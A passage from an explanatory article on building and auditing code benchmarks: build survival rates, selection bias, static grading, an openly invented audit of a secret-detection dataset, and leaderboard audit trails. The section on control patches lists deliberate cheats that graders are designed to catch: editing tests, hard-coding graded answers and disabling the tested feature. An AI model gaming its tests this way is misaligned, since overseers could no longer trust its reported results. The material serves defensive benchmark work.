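| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Changes the project's tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also resolves a recorded issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
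| Project has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Builds, and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Has a clear description | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Gives the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

About one in 920 pull requests became a task. The first three filters removed 98% of the pull requests before anyone tried to run any code, mostly because developers had not changed a test or linked an issue. Only 7% of the rest built and had a test that the change fixed.

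Using a language model to work out how to install each project cost about 9 cents per project, or $1,900 in total. The builds took about 26,400 hours of computer time, and the finished environments fill 26 tebibytes of storage. Each task that survived therefore took 6 cents, 49 minutes of computer time and 0.84 gibibytes of storage, while the text of a single function takes up a few kilobytes.

Setting up projects by hand takes far more working time. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team behind an earlier dataset, SWE-Gym, spent more than 200 hours preparing environments for 11 projects.

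Survival rates also depend on how many times the builders try to install each project. In a trial on 103 tasks, the best installation agent in *SWE-rebench V2* succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. The main collection used one attempt per project. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) got at least one task working in 31% of projects for *SWE-rebench*, an earlier Python dataset. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports 20% to 30%.

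In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did much better with an agent that could search the web for help with errors. They used it to extend SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that Zhang, He and colleagues designed to be updated regularly. The table shows five of the languages.

| Language | Candidates | Clear description | Built | Became tasks | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 700 | 300 | 217 | 138 | 19.7% |
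| JavaScript and TypeScript | 1,300 | 493 | 439 | 219 | 16.8% |
| Java | 1,200 | 508 | 396 | 160 | 13.3% |
| C and C++ | 2,200 | 997 | 822 | 253 | 11.5% |
| C# | 1,400 | 437 | 402 | 136 | 9.7% |

C# projects built most often but produced the smallest share of tasks, and Go was the reverse. Better installation tools alone won't make the mix of languages representative, because many projects that build still have no test that fails before the change and passes after it.

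### Which code gets left out

Benchmark developers often start with popular projects, which are more likely to build. For the first release of SWE-bench-Live, Zhang, He and colleagues required more than 1,000 stars and 200 forks, among other criteria. This left 2,609 Python projects, and the finished benchmark draws on 93. *MEnvAgent* (2026) sets similar limits, explicitly to avoid projects that would fail to build because of their own defects. *SWE-Next* (2026) also requires a stable test command and a manageable running time.

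The 2026 version of SWE-rebench includes only projects that fit in one container. That leaves out many business systems, which need several services, a database and a message queue running together. New features are also underrepresented, because a test for a new function often won't build until the function exists, and many pipelines discard such cases as errors. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the failed build as evidence that the feature was missing, and keeps the task if its new tests pass once the feature is added.

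Limiting the size of fixes can raise scores even without leakage or faulty tests. In the 2025 version of SWE-rebench, the reference solutions to the 294 benchmark tasks change at most three files each, and a language model rated every task low or moderate in difficulty. On SWE-bench-Live, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines.

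Builders can check for such effects by comparing the tasks they kept with those they dropped. *RealSWE* (2026) does this for 381 tasks selected from 1,229 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It compares how often one model solves them, how large the fixes are, and how evenly the tasks are spread across projects. If pᵢ is the share of tasks from project i, the effective number of projects is

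1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²).

The effective number of projects equals k if all k projects supply the same number of tasks, and is close to 1 if one project supplies nearly all of them. It was 13.9 for the selected tasks and 11.0 for the others. The selected tasks were also harder, with 53.9% solved compared with 63.0%, and had larger fixes.

This check can't detect bias from requiring code to run, because all 1,229 tasks already ran. Benchmark developers would have to make the same comparison with projects that failed to build, using something they can measure without running the code, such as the size of each change.

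### Tasks that suit static grading

Executable tests cannot measure the quality of names or comments, because renaming a method throughout a program normally leaves its behavior unchanged and comments have no effect when the program runs. A benchmark for naming methods or writing comments therefore needs stored answers or human ratings, preferably with several acceptable answers for each item.

Passwords and keys left in code are another example. To test whether one works, a grader would have to log in to someone else's service. A key that its owner has since canceled would fail this test, even though the programmer did leak it. Even builders of executable benchmarks need static detection for leaked credentials, and Badertdinov and colleagues scanned their tasks for them before release.

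Incomplete code often can't run. A completion tool has to work while a developer is halfway through a line, and a snippet from a discussion forum may lack the rest of its program. If a finished version exists, a benchmark can test the completed code. Otherwise, evaluators can only compare the suggestion with what the developer wrote or ask people to rate it.

Security scanners read millions of lines without running them, so their builders also need a way to count false alarms. The OWASP Benchmark is a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a flaw and 1,325 without. The flaws were planted by hand, so nobody has to infer the labels from a commit. In one safe program, user input goes into a table under one key, but the program runs a command that uses a fixed value stored under another, so a scanner that flags it raises a false alarm.

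Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, ran four scanners on this benchmark, and at least one flagged more than 92% of the safe programs. The best AI agent they tested reduced this to 6.3%. A benchmark that accepts only crashing inputs would not have measured either figure. But this benchmark's programs are short and artificial, so error rates on real projects could be quite different.

Some security questions need expert judgment. When a project uses a library with a known vulnerability, for example, failed attacks don't prove that the project is safe. In *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), five people with experience in software engineering and security labeled 75 such cases, at about 30 minutes per case. They first labeled the same 15 cases separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.667, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the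 remaining cases, a second person confirmed 88.3% of the labels without changes.

A model that always answered "not affected" would be right in 70.7% of cases, so VEX-Bench also requires the reason, such as the project never calling the vulnerable code. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3% of cases and the right category, including the reason, in 78.2%. VEX-Bench gives the model the whole project, so it shows that a benchmark can use stored answers without limiting the model to an isolated function.

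Static grading also gives the same answers the same score every time, on any computer, and usually takes seconds. It doesn't make the model cheaper to run. GPT-5.5 cost about $1.08 per VEX-Bench case, although the grader only had to compare labels.

### A worked audit of an invented dataset

This example and all its numbers are invented. Suppose researchers have collected 10,000 functions from open-source projects and labeled 2,000 of them "secret" because they contain a real password or key. Their detector has an F1 of 0.93 on a random split.

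Before checking the dataset, they write down the limits beyond which they would not publish it. These limits are judgments, and another task might need different ones.

| Step | Result that stops publication |
|---|---|
| State the intended use | Readers who see only the function can't decide at least 90 of 100 cases |
| Group by origin | One group supplies more than a fifth of the test set |
| Remove near-duplicates | More than five of the 100 closest remaining pairs are copies |
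| Split by date | Fewer than 150 "secret" functions remain in the test set |
| Relabel a random sample | The error interval for correct "secret" labels extends below 90% |
| Run simple baselines | The detector has no clear lead over word counts or nearest-neighbor copying |
| Report every score | The researchers can't reproduce a score or explain a large change |

A company intends to run the detector on new code in its private projects and have an employee check every warning. The test code must therefore be recent and come from projects that are not in the detector's training data. Two readers can label 96 of 100 functions without seeing any other code, so a benchmark of single functions suits this question.

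The functions come from 240 repositories, some of which are forks or renamed copies of others. Combining related repositories leaves 205 groups. The researchers keep each group within a single data split, and the largest group supplies 6% of the test set.

To remove near-duplicates, the researchers hide each possible secret and replace variable names with placeholders, so that renamed copies still match. They then cluster the functions by similarity and keep one from each cluster. Finally, they read the 100 closest remaining pairs between the training and test sets and remove the two copies they find, which leaves 7,400 functions.

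**Date.** They train on 4,600 functions written before 2024, use 700 from 2024 for validation, and test on 1,000 from 2025. They leave out the other 1,100, which are old functions from test projects or new ones from training projects. The test set has 200 functions labeled "secret". If a detector finds 80% of them, the standard error of that rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points.

**Labels.** The researchers draw 200 "secret" functions and 200 others at random from the cleaned dataset. Two people label them without seeing the stored answers, then settle their disagreements. They find that 176 of the "secret" labels are correct, or 88%. The 95% interval is

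0.88 ± 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.88 ± 0.045,

or 83.5% to 92.5%. Since this extends below 90%, they stop and relabel all 1,000 test functions. At three minutes per function, this takes each reader 50 hours. They find that 24 of the 200 "secret" labels are wrong and that 16 of the other 800 functions do contain a secret. The corrected test set therefore has 192 secrets.

Even a low error rate in the common class matters. Only 2% of the functions labeled safe were wrong, but this added 16 secrets, compared with the 24 the researchers removed.

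The researchers run both baselines described earlier, the word-count classifier and the nearest-neighbor program, at every stage. Each stage has 4,600 training functions and 1,000 test functions. Until the final correction, 200 of the test functions are labeled "secret", so changes in size or class balance can't explain the drops before then. The table gives F1 scores.

| Stage | Detector | Word counts | Nearest neighbor | Always "secret" |
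|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Groups kept whole | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Split by date as well | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Test labels corrected | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

The first row already contained two warning signs. The nearest-neighbor program scored almost as well as the detector, and the detector's score was too high, as on BigVul. With label errors like those found later, even a perfect detector would get 176 true positives, 16 apparent false positives and 24 apparent misses, for an F1 of 2 × 176 / (2 × 176 + 16 + 24) = 0.90.

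On the corrected test set, the detector makes 73 mistakes and the word-count classifier makes 115. Only one of the two is right on 92 functions, and the detector is right on 67 of these. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur far less than once in 1,000 tests, so the detector's lead is real. However, words such as "password" explain much of its score.

**Reporting.** The researchers can now publish the benchmark with all five rows, but the detector isn't ready for its intended use. It finds 156 of the 192 secrets and wrongly flags 37 of the 808 safe functions, or 4.6%. In a project with 20,000 functions and 20 secrets, it would find about 16 secrets and raise more than 900 false alarms. The employee would have to read almost 60 warnings for each real secret the detector finds.

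### The matching checks for an executable benchmark

An executable benchmark needs the same checks on origin, dates and intended use. Its tests replace stored labels, so builders also have to check the tests by running them on solutions they already know should pass or fail.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 tasks written by experienced engineers. Each task has a grader that gives partial credit, and most points depend on what the program does when it runs. The paper calls the solutions with known results "control patches".

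| Solution submitted | Required result | Tasks checked | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full marks | 100 | Broken setup or impossible test |
| Untouched project | Zero | 100 | Credit for doing nothing |
| Only a comment added | Zero | 100 | Credit for any edit |
| A different correct solution | Pass | 35 | Tests that are too narrow |
| A lazy or empty solution | Low score | 42 | Tests that check too little |
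| A deliberate cheat | Fail | 30 | A way to pass without solving the task |

The cheats include editing the tests, hard-coding answers for the graded inputs, and switching off the feature being tested. On some tasks, a solution also gets no credit unless it meets certain conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged.

The first three checks are automatic, and a task must pass all three to enter the benchmark. They would not have caught the narrow pylint test described earlier. Running that test on a different correct solution would have caught it, but 65 of the 100 tasks had no such check. A senior engineer also reviewed every task, and Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of the graders.

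To limit leakage, they barred task writers from using bugs that someone had already fixed in public. They compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. They released 24 tasks and kept 76 private. Most of the projects are public, so models have probably trained on the surrounding code, if not on the solutions.

The team chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% doesn't estimate its success on ordinary work. The choice of tasks also adds more uncertainty than chance variation between runs. For the seven models tested, the 95% margin was 3.3 to 5.5 points when it allowed for a different sample of tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points for repeated runs on the same tasks. A leaderboard that reports only the margin for repeated runs makes small leads look much more certain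 than they are.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Readers can't judge any of these checks if they see only the final score. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore proposes that no one publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It would state:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated names or other details the tests require
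- what the builders did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI announced the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without publishing its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the tasks it judged faulty and recalculate old scores.

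Publishing a full audit trail can conflict with keeping tasks secret, since a list of hidden requirements could reveal part of a solution. But builders can publish the number of tasks they removed, the results of the control patches and the error rate in a relabeled sample without showing any private task. They could let an outside reviewer inspect the rest. A public static benchmark like the invented one has no secret tasks to protect, so its builders could release every removed function, both sets of labels and the scores from all five stages.
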